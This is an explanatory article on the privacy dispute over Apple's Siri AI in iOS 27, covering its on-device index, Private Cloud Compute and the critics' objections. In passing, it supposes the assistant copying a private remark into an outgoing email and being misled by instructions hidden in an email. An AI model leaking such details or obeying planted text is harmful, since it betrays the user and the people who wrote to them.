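# The privacy dispute over Siri AI's access to messages, email and photos in iOS 27

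## What Siri AI can read and how it answers a request

Siri AI is the rebuilt version of Siri, the assistant on Apple's phones, computers and watches. Apple released it in September 2026 with iOS 27, that year's iPhone operating system. Like other chatbots, it holds a conversation and searches the web. It also searches the user's messages, email and photos for answers, and carries out tasks inside apps. Those last two abilities have set off a privacy dispute. Apple says the arrangement is private because the work takes place on the device or on servers that keep nothing. Critics object to the access itself, its default settings and documentation, or the chance that someone tricks the assistant into misusing it. Each of these arguments depends on what the software reads, when it reads it, and where the text goes.

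### From promise to release

At its developers' conference in June 2024, Apple first promised a Siri that could use personal information, but it took more than two years to deliver it. According to MacRumors' *Siri AI in iOS 27*, the new features include those Apple promised then, along with others. In May 2026, Apple agreed to pay $250 million to settle a US class action over the delay.

Apple (2026) announced Siri AI on 8 June 2026 and released it to the public on 14 September (Holt, 2026, *Siri AI is here as Apple releases iOS 27, macOS Golden Gate*). Five days before the release, Apple confirmed that the assistant would still be a beta, according to AppleInsider's *Siri AI will launch in beta, complicated by daily usage caps* (2026). It worked only in English, and people who installed iOS 27 that week had to join a waitlist. Many of them could not use Siri AI because it runs only on the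 iPhone 15 Pro and later, while iOS 27 runs on the iPhone 11 and later (MacRumors, 2026, *Reminder*). At launch, Siri AI was not available on iPhones in the EU or at all in China.

### What it can draw on

Siri AI answers requests using what Apple calls "personal context", which is information from the user's own messages, email, photos, calendar and apps. Apple's announcement lists messages, emails and photos "and more", and MacRumors adds files, notes and the calendar. In MacRumors's sample requests, a user might ask for the door code a friend texted or the lease a landlord emailed last month, or ask "Who did I have lunch with two Tuesdays ago?" Neither account mentions Safari browsing history, so its use is unconfirmed.

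Siri AI can, however, read a web page that is open at the time, because it can read the screen. In a developer session on advanced features, Apple engineer Antonio Cancio said that Siri gets only the visible text from an ordinary app. If the developer has labelled the items on the screen, he said, Siri can also look up details that the screen does not show and find items that the user selected and then scrolled out of view.

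Cancio described one more source, which users are less likely to know about. When someone sends a message or does something else in an app, the app can report it to the system. Apple calls this report a "donation". It includes the details of the action, which for a sent message can be the recipient and the text. The system keeps donations in what Cancio called a temporary transcript, which Siri uses to work out, for example, which chat app someone prefers for a particular friend.

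Apple says Siri AI can also draft emails and messages that match the tone and punctuation the user normally uses with each recipient. To do so, it would almost certainly have to draw on earlier correspondence.

### The index

Siri AI relies on the index behind Spotlight, the search function on Apple's devices. At Apple's *Keynote* (2026) on 8 June, Stacey Ford described this index as "a rich catalog your device builds of all your content". Apple rebuilt it for iOS 27. After the update, the phone indexes everything already stored on it, then adds new material almost at once. Fortune (2026) noted that this should also improve search in the Mail app.

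The index is "semantic", which means it matches on meaning as well as on exact words. Dan Niemeyer, another Apple engineer, gave an example in *Build intelligent Siri experiences with App Schemas*, a second session for developers. When someone asks for messages with a certain friend about movies, Siri finds messages that mention film titles, even if they don't contain the word "movies".

The phone indexes all its contents before anyone asks Siri a question. Ford presented the new index as a fix for ordinary search in Spotlight, Photos and Mail, well before the keynote turned to Siri. When the user later asks something, the software picks a few items from the index and passes their text to a language model. An old email can stay in the index for years without being passed to a model to answer a question. The phone can't find items it hasn't indexed yet, so a failed search in the first days,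 when indexing may be unfinished, is weak evidence that Siri AI lacks access to something.

### The orchestrator and the toolbox

The system orchestrator is the software layer between the user's question and the index, and it decides which data, tools and model a request needs. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, told reporters after the keynote that it sends each request to a model on the device or on a server, depending on the request's complexity and how much personal context it requires, according to MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026). In 9to5Mac's transcript, Federighi called the orchestrator "key to the privacy architecture of our entire system".

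The orchestrator can use the Spotlight index to find personal content, whatever is on the screen, and the App Toolbox, which gives access to actions that apps offer, such as drafting an email or adding a photo to an album. For questions about current events, it uses Apple's own web knowledge service. Apple said in its announcement that the index and the toolbox are "entirely on device", but in the keynote it described Siri answering web questions by fetching current information and then using Apple's servers to compose the answer.

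Siri therefore uses different parts of the system to find things and to act on them. Mike Rockwell, who leads the Siri team, showed both in the keynote. He asked for the photos from a weekend trip to Shasta, and Siri searched for them. He then told Siri to add only the pictures with three named relatives to a shared family album, which changed what other people could see there.

Cancio told developers that unintended side effects "are a known risk with Large Language Models", and that Siri can therefore ask the user to confirm some actions of this kind before it carries them out. Siri may change a private calendar event without asking, but may ask first if the event has other attendees. It assumes that an app's content is private to the user unless the developer marks it as shared or public, and it may skip the confirmation on that assumption. If a developer forgets to mark shared or public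 content, Siri is less likely to ask before changing it, although confirmation is most useful for such content.

### Spotlight or App Intents?

Apple's developer documentation shows that App Intents and Spotlight are two stages of the same route by which Siri AI gets data from other companies' apps. App Intents is Apple's framework through which an app describes its actions and content. The route is commonly described either as reading the data "through App Intents" or, as in Apple's announcement, as extending personal context to third-party apps "when developers integrate with Spotlight".

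The App Intents framework covers an app's content as well as its actions. In its overview for developers, Apple separates "app intents", the things an app can do, from "app entities", the data it does them with. A music app might have an intent for playing a song, and an entity for each song, album and playlist. In a mail app, each message is an entity with properties such as a title, a date and some text.

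To make content described in this way searchable, the developer also adopts an interface that adds the entities to the Spotlight index. This interface is part of App Intents, which explains much of the confusion. Apple's reference page for it, *IndexedEntity*, states that adding entities to Spotlight "makes them discoverable by Apple Intelligence", the company's name for its AI features as a whole. Cassinelli's *How To Register Relevant Content From Your App With the System* quotes an Apple session in which the speaker calls indexing the primary way that Siri retrieves an app's content. So App Intents supplies the description, and Spotlight stores and searches it. Actions do not need to be indexed, because the app declares them through App Intents and Siri runs them from there.

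Some collections are too large or change too fast to index, or are stored on a company's server. For these, Niemeyer explained, Siri can pass the user's search terms to the app when the user asks a question, and the app returns any matches. In these cases, Siri does get the data through App Intents. The app keeps control of the search, but the user loses the index's ability to match by meaning.

It is less clear how much of an app's indexed content Siri can use, and Apple's own staff have given developers different impressions. Apple sorts common kinds of content and action into predefined categories called schemas. In *IndexedEntity vs CoreSpotlight*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, an Apple engineer wrote that Siri can interact only with entities that fit a schema. Other content appears in typed Spotlight searches but not through Siri. Divya Ravi, an iOS engineer whose reply does not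 carry Apple's label, disagreed in the same thread, writing that Siri can reason over indexed content that doesn't fit a schema.

A developer's experience in another thread, *IndexedEntities and Siri AI*, supports the Apple engineer. The developer's app had indexed campus buildings and their accessible entrances at Ohio State University. Typed searches in Spotlight found the entries, but Siri AI used the web instead. An Apple employee replied that Siri cannot spontaneously read an indexed item's properties to answer a question unless the developer builds an intent for that question. Niemeyer had made a broader claim in the session, that indexing was enough for Siri to search an app's content and "use it to answer questions". But the sample app there was a messaging app whose content fitted a schema. That probably accounts for the whole difference between the two statements, since Cancio also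 told developers that search by meaning depends on the category.

Restricting Siri to categories of data that Apple has defined does little for privacy, because those categories include messages, mail and photos. A third-party chat app that takes part can open its conversations to Siri, while Siri cannot read a guide to wheelchair entrances. Early reports of Siri reading third-party apps involved less sensitive data. In July, *Siri AI can pull info from third-party apps* (Lovejoy, 2026) reported that testers of the third beta had got Siri to give the remaining battery charge from electric-car apps. This did not work when a colleague of Lovejoy's tried it with another car.

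### The models, and Google's part in them

Once the orchestrator has the material, a language model processes it. Apple lists five models in its technical account, two for the device and three for servers. Their sizes are measured in parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model.

| Model | Where it runs | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | On the device (3 billion parameters) | General tasks |
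| AFM 3 Core Advanced | On the most capable devices (20 billion parameters, of which 1 to 4 billion are active at a time) | Also speech and images |
| AFM 3 Cloud | Servers with Apple's own chips | Most server requests |
| ADM 3 Cloud (Image) | Servers with Apple's own chips | Making and editing images |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Nvidia chips in Google's cloud | Complex reasoning and tasks that use several tools |

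When Apple announced Siri AI, the only iPhones on sale that could run the larger on-device model were the iPhone Air and the two iPhone 17 Pro models. The iPhone 15 Pro uses the smaller one. Requests too demanding for the phone go to server models, which are all part of Private Cloud Compute, a system Apple designed to keep no user data.

Before the announcement, Google and Apple said in a joint statement of 12 January 2026 that Apple's next models would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology" (Google, 2026). Gemini is Google's family of AI models. By June, Apple was distancing its models from Google's. *Apple Downplays Concerns Using Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (Welch, 2026) quoted Federighi as saying that Apple uses "none of the models that Google deploys to its customers".

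Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice-president for AI, told reporters that Apple had trained the models with proprietary data and then refined them "using outputs from Gemini frontier models". MacRumors took this to mean distillation, in which a new model learns from a stronger model's answers. Subramanya was speaking of the four models built for Apple's chips. The only claim about the fifth, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, was that its quality is similar to that of Google's best models, so its exact origin is unclear.

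For the privacy of a user's email, where a model runs matters more than whether it learned from Gemini. A model that learned from Gemini but runs on a phone doesn't need to send anything to Google. Only AFM 3 Cloud Pro processes users' requests in Google's data centres, and Apple says it has extended the same protections there.

### One request from start to finish

One of Apple's examples is a hotel confirmation number in an old email. A user who booked a room in Lisbon in March, for instance, might ask Siri AI for the number.

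The first step was indexing, which the phone did long before the request. It added the email to the Spotlight index soon after the email arrived or, if the user installed iOS 27 later, during the first indexing pass after the update.

When the user asks the question, the orchestrator determines what kind of request it is. This one needs personal content, but nothing from the web and no action in an app, so the orchestrator queries the index in a search that runs on the phone. The search can cover the whole index but returns only a selection. In *Disambiguation when multiple entities match*, another thread on the developer forum, an Apple engineer wrote that the orchestrator surfaces the items that best match the request. Here those might be the hotel's confirmation, a later reminder from the booking site, and perhaps a text to a friend about the trip.

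A model then receives the question together with text from those items. Apple does not specify in its announcement whether the model gets the whole email or an extract. The closest thing to a rule is Apple's promise, in a privacy notice published before iOS 27, that the phone sends "only data relevant to your request" to Apple's servers. The software decides what is relevant, and a vague question tends to bring in more data than a precise one.

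According to the same notice, a model on the device first assesses whether it can handle a request, and the request goes to Private Cloud Compute if it needs a larger model. Finding a number in one email is a simple task that the phone can probably do itself. But Apple has not promised that it will, so the text of the email may leave the phone. In that case, a server would receive the selected text and return an answer, while the index would stay on the phone.

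A single conversation with Siri can draw on both business documents and personal messages. In the keynote, Justin Titi of Apple used a Mac to select three suppliers' quotes for a shed and asked Siri to compare them. Titi then mentioned an electrical problem that a son had described somewhere, and Siri searched messages and email until it found the son's note. Finally, Titi asked for an email to the chosen supplier, and Siri wrote it using the name and address in the documents. Titi did not name the model behind the demonstration, but Apple built AFM 3 Cloud Pro for tasks that involve several steps and several tools.

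## Apple's case: processing on the device and in a cloud that keeps nothing

Apple argues that an assistant can search someone's private messages without Apple ever seeing them. The messages and the index are already on the phone. When the phone needs a server's help, the server answers and then deletes the text it received, and Apple's staff cannot look inside the server. Federighi made the strongest version of this promise at the June media event, saying of users' requests, "They're never stored. They're never accessible to anyone" (Bloomberg Government, *Apple Downplays Concerns Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy*, 2026).

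With the older Siri, Apple could keep transcripts of requests for up to two years under a random identifier, according to its February 2026 notice *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*. Users had to trust Apple to handle those transcripts properly. With Siri AI, Apple asks them to rely on servers that it says cannot keep or reveal the data.

Apple (2025) promised that its AI servers would extend "the privacy and security of iPhone into the cloud". That promise now covers much more. Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* pointed out that every new Siri ability gives Apple's privacy system more to protect, including mail, photos and messages that Apple had spent years walling off.

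### What the phone handles itself

On-device processing means the AI model runs on the phone's own chip. *Private Cloud Compute*, the June 2024 post in which Apple's security engineers introduced the server system, gives their reasons for preferring on-device processing. Data that exists only on users' devices is scattered, so an attacker has no central store to break into. The owner controls the phone, researchers can inspect its hardware and software, and Apple has no special access to it. For example, the iPhone's file encryption prevents Apple from guessing or disabling a user's passcode.

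Apple handles some tasks on the phone, such as choosing which notifications to show first. On the newest iPhones, the larger on-device model also produces Siri's more expressive voices and tidies up dictated text.

Memory limits what the phone can do, because a language model normally has to fit entirely in working memory while it runs. According to Tom's Guide's *Siri AI may be privacy-first*, Apple's AI features need at least 8 gigabytes of memory. Even with each parameter compressed to half a byte, a model with 20 billion parameters would take up about 10 gigabytes.

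Apple gets around this by keeping its 20-billion-parameter model in flash storage, the slower memory that also holds a phone's apps and photos. Flash is too slow to supply different parts of the model for every word, so the phone selects a set of parts when it reads the prompt, loads them into working memory, and changes the selection only from time to time. The phone can therefore store a large model but use only a fraction of it at once.

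Harder requests therefore go to servers. When someone creates a picture in Image Playground, Apple's image generator, the phone sends the written description to a server model. The most complex requests can go to AFM 3 Cloud Pro in Google's data centres. For cases in between, Apple's *iPhone User Guide* for iOS 27 gives no more precise a rule than the earlier privacy notice.

Apple also has a commercial reason to keep processing on the phone, because it pays for the servers. *WWDC26* (2026), its general announcement in June, attributed daily limits on some features to their reliance on "powerful server models".

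### What leaves the phone

A request to the servers consists of the prompt, the name of the model to use, and some settings for that model. With Siri AI, the prompt can include text from the user's messages or email. The user guide repeats Apple's earlier promise that the servers process only data relevant to the request.

Apple's promise to keep nothing applies to the content of requests. Its privacy terms, dated 14 September, the day of the release, state that it may collect the approximate size of a request and its answer, the features involved, and the time the request took. Apple says that it does not link these details to a user's account and that they reveal nothing about the content. A separate notice covers what happens to data when Siri searches the web.

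Apple says some lookups don't reveal even the query to its servers. It uses a technique called private information retrieval, in which the phone and server exchange encrypted data so the phone can fetch a database entry without revealing which one. Apple gives the example of suggested images and emoji, which the phone fetches using keywords from phrases the user often types. The technique works for retrieving ready-made items, but a language model on a server needs the user's text in readable form to answer a question about it.

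### Why Apple designed its own servers

Apple's messaging service, iMessage, is end-to-end encrypted, so Apple can't read the messages sent through it. Apple can't protect requests to its AI servers the same way, because the servers must read a request to answer it.

In its 2024 post, Apple described several weaknesses of ordinary AI clouds. A provider may promise not to log users' data, but outsiders usually have no way to check, and a software update could accidentally start logging it. A phone cannot tell whether the server it contacts is running the software the provider describes. During an outage, administrators can often get into almost any part of a system, and may copy private data while trying to repair it. Criminals try to steal administrators' passwords because they give such broad access.

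Private Cloud Compute is Apple's attempt to remove these weaknesses. Apple originally built it on servers with its own chips, running a cut-down operating system based on iOS and macOS. The company set five requirements for the design.

### The five requirements

"Stateless computation" means that a server uses personal data only to answer the request and keeps none of it afterwards, which is meant to prevent a store of old requests from building up. The software that runs the model deletes a request's data when it finishes, and the server regularly clears and reuses the areas of memory that handle such data, in case something remains. A security chip called the Secure Enclave, which iPhones also contain, creates new random encryption keys for the server's storage at every restart and never saves the old ones, so anything written there before a restart is unreadable afterwards.

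Some of these measures give more certainty than others. Losing the keys makes old data unreadable even if the software has a fault, but this happens only when the server restarts. Until then, the promise depends on the software deleting the data as designed, so it matters which software the server is running. Several of the other requirements deal with that.

Apple also wants "enforceable guarantees", meaning that technology has to enforce the privacy promises and that engineers can analyse every component those promises depend on. Apple gives the example of a load balancer, which distributes incoming requests among servers. In an ordinary cloud, a load balancer may decrypt the traffic, and an engineer looking for a fault could then record thousands of users' requests.

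Private Cloud Compute prevents the load balancers that pass on requests from reading them. Before sending a request, the phone checks the certificates of the servers that might answer it, then encrypts the request with those servers' public keys. Only those servers hold the private keys needed to decrypt it, and the Secure Enclave prevents anyone from copying those keys.

The server also has to resist tampering. It runs only programs on a list that Apple has signed for that machine, and nobody can add to the list while the server is running. Apple wrote the parts that receive and distribute requests in Swift, a programming language that rules out many common memory errors, which attackers often use to take over a program.

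A rule against "privileged runtime access" limits what Apple's own engineers can do. Administrators of ordinary servers can log in remotely and inspect them from a command line. Apple left that facility out of Private Cloud Compute, along with the tools programmers use to inspect running software. The servers also have no general logging system, and can send out only certain measurements and records whose form Apple has fixed and reviewed in advance. An engineer can learn that a server is failing, but should have no way to open a user's request to find out why. This must make some faults harder to diagnose.

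"Non-targetability" is meant to stop an attacker from singling out one person. Apple assumes that a very capable attacker might get physical access to a server and extract data while the server is processing it. The company tries to make this difficult by photographing the components in high resolution at the factory, sealing each server with a tamper switch, and checking it again at the data centre. An outside observer monitors the process. In case an attacker still compromises a few machines, Apple also tries to ensure that the attacker can't direct a particular person's requests to them.

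The phone leaves the user's identity out of the information that the load balancer uses. To show that a request is legitimate, it attaches a single-use credential based on "blind signatures", which let a system approve a credential without being able to recognise it later. A relay run by another company removes the phone's internet address from the request. The load balancer then offers the phone a small group of servers without knowing whose phone it is, and only those servers can decrypt the request. To steer someone's traffic by internet address, an attacker would have to break into both the relay and the load balancer.

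This hides who sent a request but not what it contains, such as the guest's name in a hotel confirmation. If an attacker controlled a server, some requests would reach it by chance, and their text might well identify the people involved. Apple claims the attacker could read only a small share of all requests and could not choose whose requests to read.

All these protections depend on the servers running the software that Apple describes. Apple therefore requires "verifiable transparency", which is meant to let researchers check what the software does and whether the servers in use are running it. Apple records a digital fingerprint of every release in a public log, and it can't remove entries unnoticed. Each server's hardware provides evidence of which software the server is running, a process called attestation. The phone compares this evidence with the log and sends the request only if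 they match.

If Apple secretly installed software that copied users' requests, the phone should refuse to use that server. Apple could list such software in the log, but it would have to publish the software for anyone to examine. It allows itself up to 90 days after the log entry to publish it, so a phone may use new software before researchers have seen it. SecurityWeek reported that Apple also released a detailed security guide and a virtual version of the server for researchers to test.

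The design impressed specialists from the beginning. Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about AI security, called the details "pretty extraordinary" and singled out the enforceable guarantees and verifiable transparency. The security firm Trail of Bits was also positive in *PCC* (2024), but warned that the fine print hid some of the risks. It based its analysis solely on Apple's post.

### The move to Google's data centres

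For its first two years, Private Cloud Compute ran only on Apple's own hardware. On 8 June 2026, the day it announced Siri AI, Apple said it was extending the system to Nvidia chips in Google's data centres. It did so to run AFM 3 Cloud Pro, a model it had optimised for those chips. In Apple's tests, people's overall satisfaction with the model's text answers was about 10 percent higher than with those of AFM 3 Cloud, Apple's main server model, and about 14 percent higher for questions about images.

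Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the security post published that day, kept all five requirements. But Apple could no longer meet them in the same way, because much of the original design depended on its own chips and their Secure Enclave. Another company would also now run the building and the machines.

Apple's solution starts with confidential computing. Ordinary encryption protects data on a disk or crossing a network, but a computer usually has to decrypt the data in memory to work on it, and whoever controls the machine may then be able to read it. This is a particular problem in a rented data centre, where customers' software typically runs in virtual machines (simulated computers that share one physical computer), all managed by the owner's host software.

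With confidential computing, the chip isolates and encrypts a virtual machine's memory so that the host software cannot read it. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) explains how Google does this for Apple. Intel's technology protects the data on the main processor, Nvidia's protects it on the graphics chips that run the model, and Google's Titan chip checks that the machine has started with the right software. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) describes this as three layers of hardware trust.

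NVIDIA claims that "no one, not even the system's builders" can look at users' data. Apple says it does not rely on confidential computing alone, partly because of side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from indirect signs such as the time a calculation takes. Apple's caution is more convincing, because the company would have had little reason to add so many other protections if isolation by the chip were enough.

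Much of what Apple added concerns the software and equipment around the protected virtual machine. Apple treats everything from the chips' built-in software to the host system as something that could expose data, and applies its rules on transparency and staff access to all of it. Apple and Google developed open-source host software so that outsiders could inspect that layer too. Apple also keeps a permanent record of every piece of Google hardware in the system, to make it harder to add a tampered machine undetected. For any component that could leak data if compromised, hardware from at least two independent companies has to verify the software, so a fault or backdoor in one company's chip should not be enough to expose data.

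Other measures limit the damage from a successful attack. A separate process reads each request from the network before the rest of the system handles it. The software that runs the model restarts frequently, and the encryption keys are in their own virtual machine, which accepts no outside input. Google provides the machines, but Apple controls the Private Cloud Compute software, and Apple devices trust only versions that the company has approved.

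Ivan Krstić, Apple's head of security engineering, explained the reasoning at a conference in San Francisco later that month. According to Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026), Krstić ranked cloud AI systems on a scale from 0 to 3:

| Level | What protects the user's data |
|---|---|
| 0 | Mainly the provider's policies |
| 1 | Sealed systems that auditors can examine, with checks on the software that starts up |
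| 2 | Also public verification, anonymous requests and protection against targeting one user |
| 3 | Also defences against side-channel attacks and tampered hardware, with as little trust in the provider as possible |

The scale helps explain why Apple considers confidential computing insufficient by itself. A system could protect its memory well and still let an attacker pick out one user's requests. But Apple drew up the levels after building its own system, and they closely follow that system's features, so they work better as an explanation of Apple's design than as a neutral ranking of its competitors.

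Apple's own documents leave some doubt about the protections on the Google servers. Apple said in its June post that the servers would be "gradually ramping towards the complete set of protections" during the summer preview, so some people who tested Siri AI before its release may have used servers without every safeguard. Apple's user guide for iOS 27 still describes the system as running on Apple's own chips, and its promise that researchers can inspect the code refers to the servers with those chips. In June, Scientific American judged that users largely had to take Apple's word for the security of the Google arrangement until the company opened it to outside inspection.

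Users may not know when their data goes to Google's data centers. During the beta, 9to5Mac's *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google Cloud* reported that Apple had started asking for permission before some features sent data there. The examples were shape-generating tools in Apple's office apps and similar features in Freeform, its whiteboard app. The article did not report such a request from Siri. If the protections work as Apple says, Google cannot read the data, but a user might still want to know where it is.

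### How others made the case after release

Once Siri AI was out, some reviewers repeated Apple's argument in simpler terms. On 26 September, twelve days after the release, the technology site SlashGear published Ahmed's *How Much Of Your Personal Data Can iOS 27's New Siri Actually See?* (2026). Ahmed saw no need to panic that Apple could now read people's email and texts, "because it can't".

Ahmed acknowledged that Siri now has access to much more of a user's information, and noted that it often tells the user where it is looking, such as in messages or email. But Ahmed wrote that most processing happens on the phone and that more complex requests go to Private Cloud Compute.

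When the model runs on the phone, the software can read a message without anyone at Apple receiving it. This is a fair answer to people who hear that "Siri reads your messages" and may conclude that Apple does too. Still, Ahmed's "can't" is only as reliable as Apple's account of its servers. Watching Siri search a phone shows which apps it uses, but not what happens to text that leaves the device.

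Tom Pritchard of Tom's Guide had gone further in an article written before the release, calling Apple's AI features probably the most privacy-friendly available. Pritchard said that under the Google arrangement, Apple's rules prevent storage and Nvidia's hardware prevents unauthorised access. This is slightly oversimplified, since Apple's software restrictions also limit access. Pritchard accepted the privacy case but still did not want an assistant searching through personal data, an objection that even a complete defence of Apple's servers would not have answered.

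### What the argument would prove

Apple's case depends on the phone searching its index locally and sending out only what a request needs. It also depends on the servers deleting that text after answering, running exactly the software in the public log, and giving nobody a way to look inside. Finally, confidential computing and Apple's additions must work as well in Google's data centers as the original design does in Apple's.

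In that case, nobody at Apple, Google or Nvidia could read the personal data in a Siri request or build up a collection of it, and neither could an intruder who stole an administrator's password. A court could order Apple to hand over past requests from these servers, but Apple would have none to provide. These guarantees would not cover the conversation history that the Siri app stores and syncs through iCloud, which has other protections.

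Apple's argument concerns the companies that run the system. It does not establish that Siri will choose the right information, share it only with the right people, or ignore instructions that a stranger has hidden in an email. Scientific American wrote that encryption "cannot stop an assistant such as Siri from misusing the access" it has. The five requirements also give people no say in how Siri uses their messages on a friend's phone.

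In Apple's keynote, Siri wrote an email to the shed supplier for Justin Titi. If Siri had copied a private remark from the son's note into that email, and Titi had sent it without noticing, the supplier would have the remark even if the servers had deleted everything on time, no engineer had looked at the data, and every program had matched the public log.

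## The case against letting an assistant search private messages

Some critics of Siri AI think an assistant should not search people's private messages at all, even if Apple's servers protect the results exactly as the company describes.

The conservative site WorldNetDaily ran a blunt version of the case on 15 September, the day after the release. Kresak (2026) wrote the article, *Apple turns Siri A.I. into a search engine*, for the Daily Caller News Foundation, which supplies articles to other outlets. The full headline ended "for your most private data", and WorldNetDaily tagged the article "Big Brother". Yet the summary published with it quotes a sentence very close to Apple's own publicity, about helping users "find what they need in the moment". Apple and the headline writer agree on what the feature does but disagree about whether anyone should want it.

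In June, Tom Pritchard of Tom's Guide explained why he objected despite accepting Apple's privacy engineering. While reviewing Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone, he had used Magic Cue, a feature that finds personal information and offers it without being asked. During a call to the vet, it showed him the date of his dog's next appointment, which he had been meaning to ask about because he couldn't find the confirmation email. He later turned Magic Cue off, partly because he rarely used it but mainly because it felt "supremely creepy". He trusts Google less than Apple because Google makes most of its money from advertising, but Apple's privacy efforts did not change his mind.

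Pritchard was most bothered by a machine volunteering personal facts. Siri AI mostly searches when someone asks it to, so his experience with Magic Cue applies only partly. It does apply to some of what Apple announced, such as the Phone app finding useful information during a call, which is shown in an Apple picture in his article. His reaction is a good reason for him to leave the feature off, but a weak one for other people. He says that he dislikes AI in general and prefers to do things himself, so his reaction is a poor guide to how most iPhone owners will feel.

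A firmer argument, which doesn't depend on anyone's feelings, is that Siri AI makes private facts easier to find. These facts used to be scattered across thousands of messages, emails and photos, and finding one meant knowing roughly where to look. Siri AI answers plain questions from a single store, which creates two risks even if Apple's servers never fail. An unlocked phone becomes more useful to whoever is holding it, and the phone's owner depends on Apple not changing its mind about how to use the store.

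### One searchable store

Scientific American described Apple's June demonstration, in which Siri planned a party for a football match. Siri looked up the schedule, suggested dishes from the two countries playing, and searched the user's Messages history to find a mention of coconut cookies. Then it drafted an invitation with the menu. Few people would make a note of a remark about cookies, and most would struggle to find it a year later. *Siri AI Hands On* reports that a phone running the developer beta took a little over a week to index everything, which gives some idea of how much material is involved.

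Privacy law has long recognised that gathering scattered facts can do harm even when each fact was already available. In 1989 the US Supreme Court ruled that the FBI did not have to give journalists a summary of a man's criminal record, although much of the information in such summaries was public. The court saw a vast difference between records that someone could find by searching courthouses and police stations and a single computerised summary.

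Apple's defenders can reply that the iPhone has gathered these facts for years. Spotlight indexed messages and email long before iOS 27. According to Apple's notice on the older Siri, the phone already used browsing history, emails, messages, images and contacts to make suggestions, and did so on the device. The court case also concerned a summary that strangers would receive, whereas Siri gives its answers to the phone's owner.

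This is a good answer to anyone who thinks Siri AI is the first Apple software to read their messages, but a weaker answer to concerns about what that reading makes possible. The search now matches on meaning, so the person searching no longer has to guess which word the sender used. Siri can also combine what it finds in different apps into one answer. People who were comfortable with the old index have not necessarily agreed to these changes.

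The store is also less complete than the WorldNetDaily headline suggests. According to PYMNTS's *Early Apple Siri AI Can’t Read Gmail or WhatsApp Messages*, an early version for developers could not find messages in either app, because Siri needs other companies to cooperate and some of them have competing assistants. That version would have missed most of the private life of someone who mainly uses WhatsApp. But this gap protects people only by accident, and it shrinks whenever another developer takes part.

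### Someone else with the phone

Siri can answer questions such as "What is my passport number?", according to the newsletter The Default State. The person asking may not be the phone's owner. It could be a jealous partner, a colleague who borrowed the phone to make a call, or a thief who snatched it while it was unlocked.

Siri AI would give someone holding another person's unlocked phone a quicker way to pry than any the phone offered before. The usual reply is that such a person can already open Messages and scroll. They can, but scrolling takes time, and someone who has the phone for two minutes while its owner is in the shower may not find much. With Siri AI, they could ask whether anyone has mentioned a new flat or a lawyer, without knowing who sent the message or in which app, though the assistant might miss it or find the wrong thing.

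The extra risk is greatest when the person searching knows the owner and has little time. A thief who wants to empty a bank account gains less from the assistant, and an investigator with hours and forensic software may gain almost nothing. So this part of the argument matters most to people who live with someone they have reason to fear. It is based on what the software can do rather than on documented cases, and a few such cases would make it much stronger.

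Apple lets people revisit their Siri conversation history across their devices, so someone who picks up an unlocked iPad may be able to read what its owner asked on the phone that morning. But a snooper's own questions may also appear in the history, where the owner could notice them.

Letting an assistant search messages also affects the people who sent them. A woman who texts a friend about a diagnosis expects only that friend to read it, and she has no say in whether the friend uses Siri AI. Defenders can reply that the friend could always search for the text, forward it or take a screenshot, which makes it hard to argue that the sender had a right to stop a search on someone else's phone. But she was relying on her friend's discretion, and software without that discretion could copy a detail from her text into a party invitation.

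### The 2019 recordings and the settlement

Much of the distrust of Siri goes back to July 2019, when The Guardian reported that contractors were listening to a small share of Siri recordings to grade its responses. A whistleblower told the newspaper that contractors regularly heard medical appointments, drug deals and couples having sex, often because Siri had turned on by accident. Apple had not explicitly told customers in its privacy information that people might listen.

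Apple suspended the grading within days and apologised in late August. It promised to stop keeping recordings unless users opted in, and to let only its own employees listen to those.

Users sued, and Lawler reported in The Verge on 8 January 2025 that Apple had agreed the week before to pay $95 million. The plaintiffs alleged more than the newspaper had. According to Scientific American's *Is Your Tech Listening?*, they claimed that Apple's devices had recorded private conversations and used them to target advertising. They described talking about Air Jordan trainers and then seeing advertisements for the shoes, or mentioning the restaurant chain Olive Garden and then seeing advertisements for pasta.

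Apple denied the advertising claim. Apple's *Our longstanding privacy commitment with Siri* (2025) states that the company has never used Siri data for marketing profiles, made it available for advertising or sold it. Apple said it had settled to avoid more litigation over concerns it had already dealt with in 2019. The payment is not evidence that the claim was true, and coincidences like these are weak evidence, since people see many advertisements and remember the ones that match. Apple did, however, apologise for the contractor programme, which the public learned about from a whistleblower.

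Doubts about the older Siri continued after the settlement. In August 2025, CyberScoop (2025) reported research by the Israeli security firm Lumia Security, which found that Siri sent the content of dictated messages, including WhatsApp messages, to Apple's servers even when the task did not require it. The data travelled outside Private Cloud Compute. Seven months earlier, Apple had said in its statement that Siri uses "as little data as possible" when it needs a server. Lumia's finding contradicts that general claim, which is the one most customers would have remembered. It does not contradict Apple's more specific assurance that the phone does not send message contents to its servers, because that assurance was about reading unread messages aloud.

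These episodes explain why some people give little weight to Apple's assurances about Siri, even when better engineering now backs them. But the episodes involved audio or dictated text leaving the phone under an older design, so they don't show that Siri AI leaks anything.

### Can the promise change?

On the day Siri AI came out, Apple changed how it uses some Siri data. People who turn on the new assistant are asked to help improve Siri and Apple Intelligence, and can choose "Share Audio and Text" or "Not Now". AppleInsider's *Apple has altered course on using customer data to train its AI* (2026) treated this as a reversal, because Apple had assured customers that it didn't need their data to train its models. Miller's *iOS 27 adds new opt-in setting for sharing data* (2026) presented it as a smaller change. Apple would collect the same type of data as before from people who opted in,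 but would now also use it to train its Foundation Models, the general models behind its AI features.

The two accounts that Tsai (2026) compares in *Opting Into Training Siri AI and Apple Foundation Models* are compatible. In January 2025, Apple said it used opted-in recordings "solely" to help improve Siri. Twenty months later, its collection had not changed, but it was asking to use the recordings for other purposes as well.

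The new privacy terms also mention "review personnel" who may look at the shared data. AppleInsider could not tell whether these people work for Apple or for a contractor. Apple promised in 2019 that only its own employees would listen to Siri recordings, and it could easily have specified whether these reviewers are employees.

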